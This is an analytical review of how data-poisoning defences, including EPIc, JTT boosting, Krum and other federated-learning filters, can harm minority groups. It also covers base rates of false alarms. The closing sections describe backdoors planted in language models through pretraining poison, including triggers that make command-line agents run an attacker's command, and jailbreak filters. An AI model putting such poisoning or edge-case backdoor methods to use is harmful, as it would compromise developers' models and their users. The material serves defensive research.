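| JTT, Waterbirds, gradient matching | 13.3% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| JTT, CelebA, backdoor | 0.3% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds, backdoor | 0.4% | 15.8% | 16.5% |

The three backdoor results are clear, especially the one on CelebA. The gradient-matching result is weak. With five target images, a success rate of 20% means the network misclassified one of them, and an average of 13.3% means this happened in two runs out of three. A test with 100 targets gave success rates of 8.6% with normal boosting and 5.6% in the ideal version, so the effect seems to be real but small.

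The 0.3% figure on CelebA comes from a network trained with JTT. In the ideal version, JTT still boosted about a tenth of the other images, which diluted the poison to about 0.2% of the training data. An ordinary network trained on 1% poison might learn the backdoor better.

For the subpopulation attack, the researchers trained ordinary networks on CelebA. The results show when boosting is worth the risk. Worst-group accuracy is a network's accuracy on the group where it does worst, and attack success here is the relative loss of accuracy on the attacked group.

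| Poison in the data | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary | Worst-group accuracy, JTT | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 43.3% | 82.2% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.5% | 41.1% | 83.3% | 0.1% | 6.3% |
| 1% | 45.0% | 77.9% | 0.1% | 14.1% |
| 2% | 45.6% | 48.2% | 0.3% | 46.8% |

With 0.5% of the data poisoned, JTT doubled worst-group accuracy and helped the attacker fairly little, a tradeoff that a developer worried about the worst-served group would reasonably accept. With 2% poisoned, it helped the attacker a great deal, and nearly all of the gain in worst-group accuracy disappeared.

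Boosting helped the attacker in most other settings the researchers tried. When the attacker ignored the groups and chose one of the two CelebA classes, the backdoor still succeeded at least 90% of the time. A larger network, ResNet-50, raised backdoor success on Waterbirds from 20% to 71%. Success also rose, to 67%, when JTT repeated each selected Waterbirds image 20 times instead of 100. The researchers call this last result surprising, and it means the poison's share of the training data can't be the whole explanation.

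The paper predicts that several newer methods have the same weakness. Some of these look for examples on which an ensemble of networks disagrees, or on which one network's answer changes when some of its neurons are switched off at random. Such examples are usually hard to learn, and poisoned examples can be too when there are few of them. The prediction is plausible, but the paper bases it on what is known about these measures and doesn't test each method.

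### A defence that deletes isolated examples

EPIc, the filter that repeatedly drops examples with isolated gradients, flags many of the examples that JTT treats as neglected. In tests by Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, it removed poisoned images and images from the smallest group at similar rates during training. By the time it had removed most of the poisoned images, it had also removed most of the smallest group. It removed a far smaller share of the large groups and an intermediate share of the land birds on water.

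The researchers again altered the method to isolate the cause. One version of EPIc could never delete a minority example, and another had to delete minority examples as early as possible. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset and attack | Minority protected | Normal EPIc | Minority deleted early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% | 50.7% |
| Waterbirds, subpopulation | 59.1% | 55.3% | 48.1% |
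| Waterbirds, gradient matching | 50.2% | 43.5% | 44.3% |
| CelebA, backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% | 34.8% |

On CelebA, protecting the minority examples would have kept worst-group accuracy 14.3 percentage points higher. It would have hardly weakened security, since backdoor success was 0.3% with protection and 0.1% without it. Overall accuracy was 93.9% with protection and 94.0% without it, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the harm to the minority group. If blond men make up 0.9% of the test images, losing 14.3 points on them lowers overall accuracy by only 0.13 points.

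The protected version helps identify the cause, but a real defender could not run it, because it requires knowing which examples belong to a minority. The experiment shows how much deleting minority examples lowers accuracy. It does not show whether blond men would be better off with no defence, because the 54.8% is not the accuracy of an undefended network.

The CelebA figures come from a random tenth of the dataset, which contained only about 140 blond men. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues repeated the test on larger samples, and the gap shrank steadily:

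| Share of CelebA used | Minority protected | Normal EPIc | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.8% | 40.5% | 14.3 points |
| 20% | 52.3% | 43.1% | 9.2 points |
| 50% | 50.3% | 46.4% | 3.9 points |
| 100% | 45.9% | 43.6% | 2.3 points |

With the full dataset, the difference of 2.3 points could easily be chance, because the standard deviations across the three runs were 5.8 and 3.0 points. The ordinary networks in the subpopulation tests, which also trained on all of CelebA, had worst-group accuracies between 41% and 47%. Accuracy with EPIc was about the same, although the attack and training settings were different. There is therefore little sign that EPIc reduced accuracy for blond men on the full dataset.

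The evidence for some harm is fairly good. Normal EPIc had lower worst-group accuracy than the protected version in all nine settings, which covered three attacks, three poisoning rates and four sample sizes. Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but nine differences in the same direction would be unlikely if deletion had no effect. The size of the harm is much less certain, and the most quoted figure comes from the setting where the harm was largest.

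The gap may shrink because a larger sample gives each image of a blond man more similar neighbours, so fewer of these images look isolated. It may also shrink because the filter can delete many of these images and still leave enough for the network to learn from. Counting the deletions in each group at each sample size would help decide between these explanations.

The researchers also tested the run-time detector STRIP, which alters an input in several ways and flags it if the network stays confident throughout, since a trigger can keep forcing the same answer. On a network trained with JTT, every threshold that caught inputs with triggers also flagged clean ones. The researchers think JTT's strong regularisation partly caused this, because it makes the network less confident about every kind of input. If so, a method meant to help minority groups can also weaken a detector that doesn't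 filter training data.

The same tension appears in federated learning, where many participants train a model together. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair* notes that fair methods give unusual participants more weight, while robust methods exclude some participants' models.

### Using both tools together

A developer may well want both kinds of protection. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2025) point out in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* that real models need protection against several risks at once, and that combining defences can make each less effective.

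Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran EPIc on Waterbirds with the backdoor attack to find suspicious examples, then ran JTT without boosting any example that EPIc had flagged. EPIc flags more examples the longer it runs, so they tried stopping it at three points.

| EPIc | Worst-group accuracy | Attack success | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 78.0% | 20.4% | 86.7% |
| Stopped after 3 epochs | 76.5% | 14.8% | 91.9% |
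| Stopped after 5 epochs | 73.4% | 6.7% | 82.8% |
| Stopped after 7 epochs | 42.3% | 0.9% | 93.4% |
| Flags only the poison | 81.4% | 0.5% | 91.0% |

The researchers consider the attempt unsuccessful because bringing attack success below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points. At that point, EPIc had flagged so much of the smallest group that JTT could no longer help it. The last row, for a filter that makes no mistakes, confirms that the two goals are compatible if somebody can tell the examples apart.

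The result after five epochs is better than that verdict suggests, since attack success fell by two thirds and worst-group accuracy fell by 4.6 points. Some developers would accept that tradeoff, though worst-group and overall accuracy both varied by more than 7 points between runs at this setting. Developers would also have trouble knowing when to stop. They can't rely on overall accuracy, because it was highest in the setting that was worst for the minority, and they can't measure attack success without knowing the trigger.

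### What the theorem proves

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues add a theorem about rules that select examples by their loss. It covers two classes, each divided by a binary attribute, and poison made up of ordinary images with the wrong label and no trigger.

Let p_g be the average probability that JTT's first network gives to the correct label in group g. If an attacker changes the labels in that group, the average probability of the new, false label is 1 − p_g, because the two probabilities add up to 1. Let m be the group with the highest average probability, which is the easiest one. The paper assumes that

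p_m > 1 − p_g for every group g,

and concludes that

1 − p_m < p_g for every group g.

Poison made from the easiest group gets a lower average probability for its assigned label than any genuine group does. For example, if the network gives the correct label a probability of 95% for land birds on land and 30% for water birds on land, then land birds on land mislabelled as water birds get 5% for that wrong label. But this conclusion is the assumption rearranged, so it holds only if the assumption does.

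A network trained on CelebA without poison probably does distinguish blond men from non-blond men, though perhaps not by much. Its average loss was 0.07 for non-blond men and 1.90 for blond men, which corresponds to typical probabilities of about 93% and 15% for the correct label. The network therefore typically gave "not blond" a probability of about 93% for non-blond men and 85% for blond men.

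The theorem then turns averages into a statement about individual examples. Let μ_c be the average probability for a genuine group and μ_p the average for the poison. Suppose that both have the same standard deviation σ and that the two probabilities are independent. For any ε between 0 and 1, if

σ ≤ √(1/√(1 − ε) − 1) · (μ_c − μ_p)/2,

then a random genuine example has a lower loss than a random poisoned one with probability greater than 1 − ε.

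The proof sets a cut-off halfway between the two averages. Cantelli's inequality limits how often a quantity can be far from its average in one direction. It implies that at least a fraction √(1 − ε) of the genuine examples lie above the cut-off and at least the same fraction of the poison lies below it. The product of the two fractions is therefore at least 1 − ε.

The paper concludes that a loss threshold will probably fail to separate poison from minority examples. This is correct for a rule like JTT's, which upweights every high-loss example. If the poison has a higher loss than the minority group, any threshold low enough to include the minority group also includes the poison.

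But the theorem comes close to showing that poison and minority examples can be told apart, because it implies that loss would detect this poison with an AUROC above 1 − ε. With ε at 10%, the assumptions require the two averages to be at least 8.6 standard deviations apart. The cut-off in the proof then has at least 94.9% of the genuine group on one side and at least 94.9% of the poison on the other. A defender who knew the cut-off could delete the examples with the highest loss and boost the ones just below them.

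Finding that cut-off without knowing which examples are poisoned is a problem the theorem doesn't solve. The required separation is also unrealistic. Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so σ can't exceed about 0.12, and it must be much smaller if the two averages are close. Photographs of blond men probably vary more than that.

The experiments are better evidence that poison and minority groups are hard to tell apart. GEORGE put most of the poison and most of the smallest group in the same small cluster, even when it could choose the number of clusters, and EPIc deleted both at similar rates. JTT's selection rates are less informative because JTT selects every misclassified example, whether the network gave its label a probability of 5% or 30%. It could therefore select both kinds even if their losses were very different.

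The result also depends on which images the attacker chooses. With JTT, a backdoor made from images of non-blond men succeeded 97.7% of the time, while one made from images of blond men labelled "not blond" succeeded 0.1% of the time. The first network already tends to label blond men "not blond", so its predictions probably matched the labels on many of the poisoned images, and JTT would not have boosted those images.

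### Evidence from other studies

Other defences have the same problem as EPIc. Baracaldo, Eykholt and colleagues evaluated several, including filters and training methods that don't try to identify poison, in *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias* (2022). They proposed a metric for harm to subpopulations and found that many of the defences improved security but reduced fairness. In the 2023 version of the paper, they reached the same conclusion with a metric adapted from fairness research, which they recommended for routine tests of defences.

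A developer without group labels can still look for uneven deletion. Armory's *Poisoning*, the documentation of a toolkit for testing defences, describes a measure called filter bias. A separate, already trained network computes a representation of every example. The toolkit then divides each class into typical examples and outliers, according to how well each one fits its cluster. If C₁ and C₂ are the two parts of a class and f counts the examples that the filter removed,

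filter bias = f(C₁)/|C₁| − f(C₂)/|C₂|.

If a filter deletes 70% of the Japanese stop signs and 1.4% of the American ones, and the toolkit has separated the two, the filter bias is the difference, 0.686. A value of 0 means equal treatment. A similar measure, model bias, compares the trained network's accuracy on the two parts. Both measures depend on the separate network distinguishing the two kinds of sign. If it represents them alike, the toolkit could report no bias even though the filter had deleted every Japanese sign.

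Defences against evasion attacks, in which an attacker alters an input to a finished model, can also have unequal effects. Richards, Raff and Matuszek (2023) found that performance under these defences differed between subpopulations. This makes the results on poisoning more believable but doesn't replicate them.

There seem to be few direct replications. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues presented their study at a conference in 2024, and no independent team appears to have repeated the EPIc experiment since. In their October 2026 review, *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues warn that a defence "may mistake benign subgroup differences for malicious behavior" and ask researchers to report results for each subgroup. The review contains no new measurements, and the papers it cites beside the warning are mainly about attacks. Researchers are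 also developing detectors for data with classes of very unequal size, such as the certified detector in *RPP* (2026), but a rare group inside a large class is a different problem.

Filtering doesn't always harm minority groups. When Tamang poisoned 10% of the chest X-rays, activation clustering caught nearly all the poison without flagging a clean image in any of the five runs, so no minority group would have lost clean images. But the poison made up more than a quarter of its class, which made it much easier to detect than a few dozen poisoned images would be.

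One result from Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues fits their argument less well than they suggest. On Spawrious, a benchmark for studying misleading correlations in images, JTT selected 97% to 100% of the poison but at most 10% of any genuine group, rates that would make a reasonable poison detector. JTT therefore doesn't always confuse rare groups with poison, and it probably matters whether the dataset contains a group that JTT's first network gets almost entirely wrong.

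There is almost no evidence on how filtering affects minority groups in language models. The same paper tested AFR, a method that boosts minority examples, with the subpopulation attack. With 1% poison, attack success was 14.4% with AFR and 5.3% without it. The dataset was MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, according to the paper's text, but CelebA according to the table's caption. MultiNLI seems more likely, because the ordinary networks' worst-group accuracy was about 70%, compared with 45% on CelebA at the same poisoning rate. Even if the dataset was MultiNLI, the experiment tested boosting in a classifier, so it doesn't show what happens to a dialect or a less common language when a developer filters the training text of a large generative model.

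### From birds to people

The Waterbirds results support the claim that when a network relies on a shortcut, a filter that removes isolated examples tends to delete the ones where the shortcut fails. These are often the examples that would most help the network learn a better rule. The results aren't evidence about any social group, because the minority in Waterbirds consists of birds in front of the wrong background.

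CelebA contains photographs of people, but the conclusion about them is narrow because only blond men are at risk. Men as a whole are not a minority in the dataset, since non-blond men make up 40% of it and are among the easiest examples to classify. The harm to blond men is that a network gets their hair colour wrong. Their photographs count as unusual only because the researchers chose to predict hair colour, and the same photographs might be ordinary if the task were to recognise spectacles.

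Whether a filter harms a social minority therefore depends on the task as well as the group's size. A medical classifier might rely on a sign of disease that looks different on dark skin. If its training data contained few patients with dark skin, their images could be hard to learn in the same way as images of water birds on land, and a filter like EPIc might delete them. If skin colour didn't affect the image features that matter for the task, the filter might be no more likely to delete these patients' images than anyone else's. Testing this would require medical images with reliable records of skin tone, and a count of how many the filter removed from each group.

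## Honest participants with unusual data in federated learning

In federated learning, training examples never leave the people or organisations that own them. A server sends the current model to a group of participants, called clients, which might be phones, cars or hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back only the changed weights. If w is the server's model, wᵢ the model that client i returns and nᵢ the number of examples it holds, the standard method changes the model to

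w + Σ (nᵢ/n)(wᵢ − w),

where n is the total number of examples held by the clients in that round. The server then starts another round. The difference wᵢ − w is the client's update, and a defender must judge it without seeing the examples behind it.

Suppose the road-sign company trains its classifier in customers' cars instead of collecting their photographs. A car in Japan sends an unusual update because stop signs there are red triangles, and so does a car whose owner has labelled stickered stop signs "speed limit". The company can't look at either car's photographs or labels to find out why its update is unusual.

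### Rules that discount distant updates

Plain averaging gives no protection against even one attacker. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that a client who knows the other updates can make the average equal anything it likes. They propose a rule called Krum. If n clients send updates and at most f of them are malicious, Krum works as follows:

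1. For each update, find the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours to get the update's score.
3. Apply the update with the lowest score and ignore all the others.

Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores instead of only one. Practitioners generally prefer it, but nobody had proved it robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

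*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses the trimmed mean, in which the server sorts the clients' values for each weight in the model, drops the k largest and the k smallest, and averages the rest. This can remove whatever is distinctive about an update, even though it rejects no client outright. Suppose ten cars take part, k is 1, and the Japanese car's update changes some weight by 0.5 while the other nine hardly change it. The ordinary average is then about 0.05, and the trimmed mean is about 0.

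Blanchard and colleagues' proof for Krum assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, so an update far from the others must be due to either chance or an attack. They also list biases in how data are divided among machines as one possible cause of the failures Krum should tolerate, which would make the Japanese car a fault rather than a source of useful information.

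Other rules have the same difficulty. Bareilles and colleagues measure a rule by the worst possible value of

‖F − x̄‖² / (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²),

where F is the rule's output, the xᵢ are the honest updates and x̄ is their average. For any rule that keeps this ratio finite, the worst value is at least f/(n − 2f).

An example with ten cars, two of which may be malicious, shows why. Suppose eight cars send 0 and two send 1. If the two are attackers, the honest cars agree exactly, so the rule must output 0 to keep the ratio finite. But the two could be honest Japanese cars, with two attackers among the other eight. The honest average is then 0.25, but the rule still outputs 0 because it receives the same ten numbers. Its squared error is f/(n − 2f), or one third, of the honest cars' spread. Any rule with this guarantee therefore gives the Japanese cars no influence in this case. The guarantee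 also allows larger errors as clients' data become more varied, because the spread in the denominator grows.

### Backdoors made from genuine examples

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) introduced edge-case backdoors, which make a model misclassify genuine but rare inputs that carry no sticker or other artificial mark. The attacker collects examples that each have a probability of at most p, for some small p above 0, and gives them whatever labels suit the attack.

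In the main example, the researchers labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes "truck". CIFAR-10 has a class for aeroplanes but contains no Southwest planes. They downloaded 245 photographs, kept some for testing and rotated the rest to make 784 training images. In other versions, they labelled handwritten 7s from Swedish church records "1", and labelled positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos "negative". The inputs are all genuine and only the labels are wrong, but in federated learning the server receives neither the inputs nor the labels.

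Wang and colleagues also suggest that an attacker can check whether the examples are rare enough by fitting several normal distributions to a network's late-layer activations and calculating each example's probability density. This density is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance, so attackers can use a defender's outlier score to choose their targets.

Wang and colleagues gave the attacker all, half or a tenth of the edge-case examples and divided the rest, correctly labeled, among honest clients. In all five tasks, the backdoor worked less well as the honest clients' share grew, although it was still fairly strong when they held half. An honest client with photographs of Southwest planes therefore helps defend the model, and a rule that rejects its updates removes that protection.

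### The airline experiments

Wang and colleagues tested which clients Krum and Multi-Krum reject by dividing the Southwest images between the attacker and ten honest clients. Ten of the 200 clients took part in each round. Krum never selected an update from a client with Southwest images, honest or not. Krum uses only one of the ten updates in each round, so being passed over once means little, but these honest clients never directly influenced the model during training.

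Multi-Krum occasionally accepted updates from honest clients with Southwest images, but only when several of them took part in the same round. If the server chooses ten clients at random, each of these clients would be joined by another in only about a third of the rounds it takes part in.

A second experiment measured how rejection affects the model. The researchers divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 90 clients, who all took part in every round. They gave one honest client 588 extra images of planes from WOW Airlines, correctly labelled "airplane". For 50 consecutive rounds, the attacker trained on images of Southwest planes labelled "truck".

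They measured fairness with the accuracy-parity ratio, p_min/p_max, where p_min and p_max are the model's lowest and highest accuracies on any client's data. A ratio of 1 means the model is equally accurate for every client, and 0 means it gets every example wrong for at least one client. If a model is 90% accurate for 89 clients and 45% accurate for one other, the ratio is 0.5, although the average accuracy across clients is 89.5%.

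Krum rejected the attacker's updates, and the backdoor mostly failed. It also rejected the client with the WOW images, and the model then classified those planes poorly, which lowered the ratio. Without a defence, both that client and the attacker took part, so the ratio was higher but the backdoor worked.

This is good evidence that Krum can exclude an honest client whose data the model needs, but the experiment has two weaknesses. First, an even share of CIFAR-10 is about 550 images, so the extra images more than doubled this client's data. Wang and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that clients with more data tend to send larger updates, so some of the distance may come from the amount of data rather than its rarity. Second, Krum keeps only one update per round, so it is likely to lose any knowledge that only one client has. A test with Multi-Krum, which would have kept most of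 the clients, would be better evidence about rules that people use.

A more careful attacker can avoid rejection. Wang and colleagues tested one that repeatedly pulls its model back to within a small distance of the server's during training. With a well-chosen distance, it got past every defence they tried. Krum strengthened the attack in some cases, because it could select the attacker's model and ignore all the honest ones. An honest client has no reason to disguise its update, so these rules can reject an honest client with unusual data while accepting a malicious one.

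Adding random noise to the averaged model weakened the backdoor without singling out any client. But as the noise increased, accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes fell more than accuracy on ordinary images.

### Safety in numbers

The Multi-Krum result suggests that honest clients with similar data can protect one another. As a simplified example, suppose ten cars take part, f is 2, and Multi-Krum keeps the eight updates with the lowest scores. Cars of the same kind send identical updates, and the squared distance between any two kinds is 1. A car's score is the sum of the squared distances from its update to the six nearest ones, so every American car below scores 0.

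| American | Japanese | Malicious | Scores of the others | Multi-Krum discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | Japanese 6, malicious 6 | both |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | Japanese 5, malicious 6 | the malicious car and one Japanese car |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | Japanese 6, malicious 5 | the Japanese car and one malicious car |

An update looks less suspicious when another client sends a similar one, whether or not the clients are honest. Adding a second Japanese car is enough to get one Japanese update accepted, and adding a second attacker is likewise enough to get one attacker's update accepted.

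Singh, Blanco-Justicia and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Fair Detection of Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning on Non-i.i.d. Data*, use this idea to protect minorities. They reason that a group of similar outliers may be a minority, so the server should discard only isolated updates. They propose three methods:

- **Microaggregation.** Clients who belong to a minority disclose attributes such as sex or ethnicity, and the method forms groups of at least k similar clients. It trains a model for each group and looks for outliers only within the group.
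- **Gaussian mixture.** The server fits several normal distributions to the updates and discards any update that is unlikely under all of them together.
- **DBSCAN.** The server clusters the updates, as Telltale clusters loss histories, and discards any that belong to no cluster.

They compared these methods with a rule that discards updates whose distance from the average is unusual. Each test had one attacker, who changed some labels. The table shows the share of honest minority updates that each method wrongly flagged over 100 rounds. These shares are calculated from the paper's counts, assuming every client sent an update in every round.

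| Dataset and minority | Distance rule | Microaggregation | Gaussian mixture | DBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes, Black people | 9.6% | 5.4% | 6.9% | 6.6% |
| Olympic athletes, men from 19 Asian countries | 13.3% | 7.3% | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| Bank customers, divorced people | 14.3% | 8.3% | 9.1% | 8.6% |

The new methods reduced these false alarms by between 28% and 45%. But the minorities were fairly large, making up 19 of 50 clients in two of the tests and 29 of 90 in the other. Many of these clients must also have held the same records, because the income data include only 4,228 Black people, while 19 clients with 1,500 records each need 28,500. The overlap probably made their updates more alike and easier to recognise as a group.

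The tests also don't cover several attackers sending similar updates, which is the obvious way to defeat a rule that discards only isolated ones. Singh and colleagues leave collusion to future work. Microaggregation also relies on people revealing sensitive attributes in a system meant to protect their privacy, and an attacker could lie about those attributes to join a group that suits the attack.

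### False alarms in recent detectors

Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) report that when clients hold different proportions of each class, defences often flag honest outliers and miss carefully made malicious updates. Some newer papers report how often this happens.

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several detectors with no attacker present, so every flagged client was a false alarm. On CIFAR-10, FLAME kept an average of 57% of the honest clients per round, and FLDetector kept 65%. DeepSight and SafeFL-CL, one of the two detectors the paper proposes, kept all of them.

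FLAME and FLDetector wrongly flagged a smaller share of honest clients during one attack on CIFAR-10 than when there was no attack. FLAME's rate was 28% with the attack and 43% without it, and FLDetector's was 5% with it and 35% without. (The paper calls the attack figures false-negative rates, but its accuracy figures add up only if they are false-positive rates.) A test that always includes attackers can therefore make a detector look safer for honest clients than it is.

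SafeFL-CL builds 100 artificial examples from the early history of the shared model, measures each client's loss on them and keeps the clients whose losses form the largest cluster. During those early rounds, the server uses only the largest cluster of updates, so the artificial examples might contain nothing about a rare group. The main CIFAR-10 test wouldn't reveal this, because no client's data were unique. Half of the images in each class went to a group of about ten clients, which gave them similar data.

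The precise figures should also be read with some caution. The paper's other detector, SafeFL-ML, is designed to flag about half of the clients in every round, yet it reportedly kept 94% of honest clients when there was no attack.

Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, varied how unevenly the data were divided. They trained on handwritten digits with 50 clients, ten of them malicious, and chose ten clients at random for each round. The server applies each update separately and measures the change in accuracy on 1,000 validation images. If g is that change, the client's score is

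z = (g − median g) / s,

where s measures the typical spread of the changes in that round. The server rejects an update if z is below −3.5. It also rejects updates that are unusually large or point in a different direction from most of the others.

| How uneven the data were | Honest updates kept | Malicious updates rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately | 90.3% | 95.8% | 98.4% |
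| Severely | 76.9% | 88.6% | 95.3% |

With severely uneven data, an average round has eight honest clients and two malicious ones, so the server rejects about 1.8 honest updates and 1.8 malicious ones. Shrestha and Joshi point out that their totals don't show which honest clients' updates were rejected, or whether those updates came mainly from the clients with the most unusual data.

*FedEDAuth* (2026), a detector designed for use in spotting counterfeit computer chips, flagged no honest clients in tests with 45 honest clients and 5 malicious ones. But according to the paper, the gap between honest and malicious clients will probably narrow if the honest clients' data differ more. Given Shrestha and Joshi's results, a perfect record on similar clients is weak evidence of how a detector will treat a client with rare data.

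### Exclusion for a round or for good

Most of these rules make a new decision in each round. Dou and colleagues ignore a flagged client for that round only, partly because permanent removal could exclude honest clients. This helps if false alarms fall on different clients each time. If a detector flags 23% of honest updates at random, a client that takes part in 100 rounds still contributes about 77 times. But a car in Japan has unusual data in every round, so the same detector might reject it every time. Krum, which also decides again each round, never selected the clients with Southwest images.

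Tracking past behaviour doesn't necessarily help such a client. Shrestha and Joshi give each client a trust score, which determines how much weight its accepted updates get. The score includes a bonus for doing better than the client's own recent average. This bonus can help a client recover from a temporary mistake, but a client whose data are always unusual doesn't improve and so doesn't receive it. Shrestha and Joshi suggest a period of probation instead of a single permanent threshold, though they haven't tested it.

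Their results also suggest that rejecting updates may be unnecessary for some attacks. With severely uneven data, a version that accepted every update and weighted it by trust reached 96.4% accuracy, slightly more than the version that rejected updates. Plain averaging reached 79.6%. Weighting lets an unusual client keep some influence. But the attackers in this test changed every label, which clearly lowers accuracy. An edge-case backdoor might hardly affect accuracy on the validation images, so the attacker could keep a high trust score.

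*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) also avoids excluding clients. It tracks each client's loss across rounds and looks for sudden jumps or a failure to improve. This should be fairer to a client whose loss is high but falls steadily, though a client with very hard examples might also fail to improve.

Another option is to have groups of clients train separate models that then vote, as in the partition methods for ordinary training data. *CARVY-FL* (2026) groups clients by the kinds of data they hold instead of at random, for cases where different clients have entirely different classes. Voting avoids having to decide which clients are malicious, but, as with the partition methods, the other groups can outvote the only one that has learned from a Japanese car.

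## What false alarms cost

A detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean data can still be wrong about nearly everything it flags, because poisoned examples are usually far rarer than 1%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about software that searches computer activity logs for break-ins. The base rate is the share of all cases that are attacks.

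### Base rates

Axelsson begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. The disease affects 1 person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being sick.

He then imagines a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If I means that a record comes from an intrusion and A means that the detector raises an alarm, the precision is

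P(I | A) = P(I)P(A | I) / [P(I)P(A | I) + P(not I)P(A | not I)].

Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false-positive rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at that false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms are correct. If it catches every intrusion but its false-positive rate is 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are correct. When attacks are this rare, the share of correct alarms depends mostly on the false-positive rate.

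The same arithmetic applies to training data. Suppose a developer has a million examples, of which 250 are poisoned and 10,000 belong to a minority group. The detector treats the groups differently (the numbers are invented):

| | Examples | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 250 | 95% | 238 |
| Clean, minority group | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
| Clean, everything else | 989,750 | 0.8% | 7,918 |
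| Total | 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 10,156 |

The overall false-positive rate is about 1%, and about 2.3% of the flagged examples are poisoned. The minority group makes up 1% of the data but a fifth of the false alarms. For half of the flagged examples to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to fall by a factor of about 42, to about 0.024%.

### How common poison is

In October 2025 experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size tested, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Poisoned documents can therefore make up a smaller share of a larger dataset without becoming less effective.

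This makes precision worse for larger models. The largest training set had 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean documents were equally long, there were about 155 million of them. The detector in the table would wrongly flag about 1.5 million, and only one in 6,500 flagged documents would be poisoned.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when the trigger made a model switch from English to German and when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

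Later work suggests that some behaviours need more than 250 poisoned documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested attacks meant to make command-line agents run an attacker's command. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed in all five settings. With 2,500, it succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of test prompts. When poison made up 0.1% of the training text, that share reached 92.7% in the most successful setting. The results for small amounts of poison come from single training runs, and one run with 50,000 documents did slightly worse than the run with 2,500, so the exact figures are unreliable.

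*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied a subtler effect, adding text to public discussion pages to make models prefer one named entity over another. In a 65-million-parameter model, the preference rose from 55.3% to 58.3% when poison was 0.001% of the tokens, and to 73.9% when it was 0.1%. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, left about 40% of the effect in that model but less than 15% in models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

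A developer therefore can't assume one base rate. If 1,000 of the million examples were poisoned instead of 250, the same detector would have a precision of 8.7%, so more than nine in ten of the examples it flagged would still be clean.

### Who pays for a mistake

Deleting the flagged examples would remove 1% of the training set, which would probably make little difference to overall accuracy, and 20% of the minority group's examples. The group's loss might be harmless if the remaining 8,000 examples resemble the deleted ones. But a detector tends to flag the most isolated examples, which have the fewest substitutes. Feldman and Zhang's memorisation experiments showed how much accuracy on similar rare cases can fall when such examples are left out of training.

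If people check the flagged examples before anyone deletes them, false alarms take up their time. At two minutes each, checking 10,156 examples takes about 340 hours, or nearly an hour and a half for each poisoned example found. For the training set of 155 million documents, the same check would take about 25 years of full-time work.

False alarms also make people stop paying attention. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, cited by Axelsson, suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. At a precision of 2.3%, about 98 of every 100 flagged examples are false alarms, and a bored reviewer could easily approve the other two.

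A run-time detector's false alarms harm the model's users, and a person who writes in an unusual dialect or asks about an unusual subject may trigger the same false alarm every day.

### Published rates from deployed filters

The nearest equivalents in everyday use are filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get forbidden help from a model. These filters look for dangerous content instead of triggers, but they also have to find a few attacks among many ordinary requests.

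In automated tests, the filter in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It did not produce a statistically significant rise in refusals on a sample of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a newer version refused 0.05% of production traffic, and United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* gives 0.38% for the older one. By comparison, the run-time backdoor monitor that Min and colleagues tested on language models blocked 12% to 16% of clean inputs.

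The newer filter, described in Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, has two stages. A probe that uses little compute reads the model's internal activations during every conversation, and a stronger classifier examines only the exchanges the probe flags. According to United Nations University, the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges. The full system blocks 0.05%, so refusing everything the probe flagged would have blocked about a hundred times as many exchanges.

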